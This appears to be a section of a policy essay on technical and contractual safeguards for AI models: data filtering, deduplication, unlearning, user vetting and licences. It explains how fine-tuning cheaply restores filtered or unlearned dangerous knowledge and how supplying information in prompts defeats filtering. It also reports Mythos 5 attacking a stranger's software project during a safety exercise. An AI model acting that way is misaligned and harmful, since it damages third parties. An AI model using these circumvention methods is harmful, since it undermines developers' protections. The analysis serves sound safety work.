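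Suppose a closed model released in September can do something dangerous, and its classifiers keep the public from using that ability. If open models catch up at the average rate, anyone can have the same ability without a classifier around the end of the year. The restriction still delays public access by a few months, a kind of delay the AI Security Institute calls an adaptation buffer. That may be long enough to repair a popular web browser, but it is very short for replacing the software in a power station or developing a vaccine. An open model might match a closed one in programming but be far behind it in virology, so a developer who relies on this delay should estimate it for the particular danger.

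The lag matters much less for copyright. A publisher can sue a company whose chatbot recites a novel even if anyone can already extract the same novel from Llama. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot offer a filter as a defence and has to rely on how little the model memorised, as Meta did in *Kadrey*.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. Forkast points out that people can copy the weights of Kimi K3 and run them on computers cut off from the internet, where nobody can monitor their use. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so running the model takes expensive hardware, which will stop some people but not a well-funded group. The developer of an open-weight model must therefore build in any protection before release.

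### Removing material before training

*Deduplication* is the simplest way to reduce memorisation. A program searches the training data for passages that occur many times and deletes the extra copies, so that the model trains on each passage less often. This does little harm to the model, because it would learn hardly anything new from the hundredth copy of a passage.

Deduplication helps with passages in which the model would change a few words, where text-matching filters are weakest. A filter can miss the altered version, but a model that never memorised the passage cannot produce it. However, a program that looks for exact repeats will miss copies with different formatting or small errors, and a model may memorise a passage that appears only a few times in its training data. Even with deduplication, the developer has still copied the work to train on it. Deduplication also does very little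 about dangerous knowledge, because the same fact appears in many wordings.

*Data filtering* removes every document on an unwanted subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether it could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design, and varied the filtering:

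1. A language model read 24,453 documents on risky biology and listed their characteristic terms.
2. A program searched all the training data for those terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
3. In the strict version, the researchers threw out all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which cut the loss at that stage from 9.4% of documents to 5%.

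The milder version's filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology. Someone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers also used a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

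O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred.

That is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think finding the right text to train on would be harder. They used an existing collection, whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. A collection of real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to assemble.

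Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find the missing information itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the paper can read it without a model's help. That is more reassuring about isolated facts than about a long technical paper that a novice would not understand unaided.

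These were small models that had not been trained to hold a conversation. The experiment cannot rule out that a model hundreds of times larger might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

### A filtered model with strong hacking skills

Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability rose steadily during development. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

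To measure the effect, it gave models the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
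| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Further training had raised the score by 57 points. Removing the security material lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain, and the released model is still very good at hacking.

Filtering probably achieved so much less here than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a further-trained version of K3, so filtering the later training data could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Second, hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents, and that it does not prevent general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking seems to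 fall somewhere between those facts and those tendencies.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot does not say that the released model is harmless. By its account, K3.1 Pro trails closed models that the public has had for at least three months. But those closed models come with output restrictions. Fable 5.1, for example, redirects requests to write exploits to a weaker model, so the public cannot easily get from it what anyone can get from Kimi. DeepSeek's score supports Moonshot's case better, because it suggests that an open model with slightly stronger hacking skills already existed. However, all these figures come from Moonshot's own test and describe the model as released, so they do not show how much of the lost skill someone could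 restore by training it on security material.

Governments may not leave such decisions to developers. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that help find software flaws.

### Unlearning

A developer may discover only after training that a model has learned something it should not have. A court might order the developer to remove some song lyrics, or a patient might ask it to remove her medical history. Retraining the model without the material is the surest remedy, but it is extremely expensive for a large model. *Unlearning* methods try to get the same result by adjusting the trained model's weights.

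Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains small additions to the model on two sets of examples. The additions must leave the model's internal calculations unchanged on harmless text but push them in an unrelated direction on unwanted text, so that the model can no longer use what it learned about the unwanted subject. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this suppressed risky biology knowledge about as well as data filtering did, as long as nobody altered the model.

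Fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid the suppression. Those articles could hardly have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models showed no such recovery. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents might therefore undo the unlearning without noticing.

A developer may have to remove something from the weights themselves, as the Munich court required in *GEMA*. If it uses unlearning to remove the lyrics and ordinary further training brings them back, it will struggle to argue that it had stopped storing them. Unlearning can also damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

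Circuit breaking is still useful as an extra layer. It stopped models from using risky information in the prompt, which filtering could not do, and models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. Every combination failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology by training them on rewritten papers full of errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

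### Deciding who gets access

A classifier usually cannot tell whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, because both may use the same words. Checking who is asking can help. Suppose a stricter classifier would refuse 500,000 harmless requests a year, 400,000 of them from scientists at known laboratories. If the developer vets and exempts those scientists, it can use the stricter classifier for everyone else and wrongly refuse only 100,000 requests.

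Anthropic does this with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which differ in both safeguards and access. The company's June 2026 launch announcement for the fifth version, as Anthropic describes it, shows that Mythos users do not simply get a model without restrictions:

| Version | Who may use it | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | On | On |
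| Mythos 5 for cybersecurity | Selected defenders and infrastructure companies | Off | On |
| Mythos 5 for biology (planned at launch) | Selected researchers | On | Off |

Each group gets only the exemption its work requires, so an account stolen from a security firm should be of little use to someone planning a biological attack.

By September the company had set up two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that it also relaxed the restrictions on the public version, which could now look for flaws in software but not write code to exploit them. Better classifiers and vetting thus partly served the same purpose, since users have less reason to apply for Mythos when the public model accepts more of their harmless requests.

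Vetting takes time and leaves people out. At its launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government on admitting others. A hospital in Nairobi that wanted to test its own network had to wait, even if its intentions were honest. Identity checks for ordinary users would burden far more people, and a leaked passport database would cause further harm. However, nationality checks might have let Anthropic avoid suspending Fable 5 for everyone in June.

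Knowing who is asking also makes it easier to notice a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking questions, which a filter that checks each answer separately will miss. To help detect such projects, Anthropic at first insisted on keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Customers complained, and in September the company announced a system in which businesses store the records themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects confidential work, but it is probably better suited to catching a rogue employee than a company whose managers are involved in the plan.

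Access checks are also meant to slow *distillation*, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic says distillers use thousands of fake accounts and may release the resulting model without adequate safeguards. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 with Fable's answers. If he is right, restrictions on a closed model also affect what the next open model can learn from it. K3 was comparatively weak at hacking, possibly because Fable's classifiers blocked the answers it could have learned this from. But any such benefit was brief, because K3.1 Pro had strong hacking skills within three months.

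An approved user can still misuse a model or lose control of an account. Vetting users also doesn't prevent harm they never intended. The testers at the AI Security Institute were highly trustworthy, but Mythos 5 still attacked a stranger's software project during their exercise.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining vetting with data filtering. A developer could train one model on data that leaves out the risky biology, and connect it to a database of the omitted papers only when a vetted scientist is using it. A jailbreak of the public version would then reveal much less, because the knowledge would not be in the model. Their results support part of this idea, since the filtered models used such papers well. Whether a large model could do advanced research this way is unknown.

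### Licences with restrictions in the contract

In June 2024 Universal Music and other record companies sued Udio, whose software generates songs from written descriptions, for training on their recordings without permission. Universal and Udio settled on 29 October 2025. Udio agreed to pay compensation and took a licence for a new subscription service, planned for 2026 and trained on authorised music. Meanwhile, it kept its existing service running as a "walled garden", where people can make and play songs but not take them elsewhere. Udio also agreed to add filtering and fingerprinting, which identifies a recording by its sound.

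Udio's wall is also an output restriction, but it limits where a song can be distributed rather than what it may contain. That makes it useful against market dilution, the harm Judge Chhabria feared in *Kadrey*. A content filter lets through a new song in a familiar style, but if the song cannot leave Udio, it cannot compete with human musicians on Spotify.

Universal also gets benefits that even a perfect filter could not provide. It is paid for the use of its recordings in training, and its artists can choose whether to take part. If songs leak out, Universal can rely on the contract instead of having to prove in court that each song infringes copyright. Udio benefits too, because its right to train on Universal's music no longer depends on a fair use defence or on how well a filter performs in a test.

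Udio's customers bore much of the burden of its deal with Universal. The company disabled downloads as soon as it announced the deal, then gave customers 48 hours to retrieve the songs they had made after they protested. The deal gives Udio no rights to anybody else's music, and licences are easier to negotiate for a company with a large catalogue than for a songwriter with a dozen songs. Blocking downloads also doesn't fully prevent copying, since anyone can record a song while it plays through a loudspeaker.

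A developer of a general chatbot would find this model hard to copy. People use chatbots to write letters and programs to use elsewhere, so a closed platform would defeat the purpose. The training text also has millions of owners. For dangerous knowledge, the developer would have no one to sign a contract with, because no one owns the chemistry of nerve agents and the people an attack would harm cannot negotiate terms in advance.
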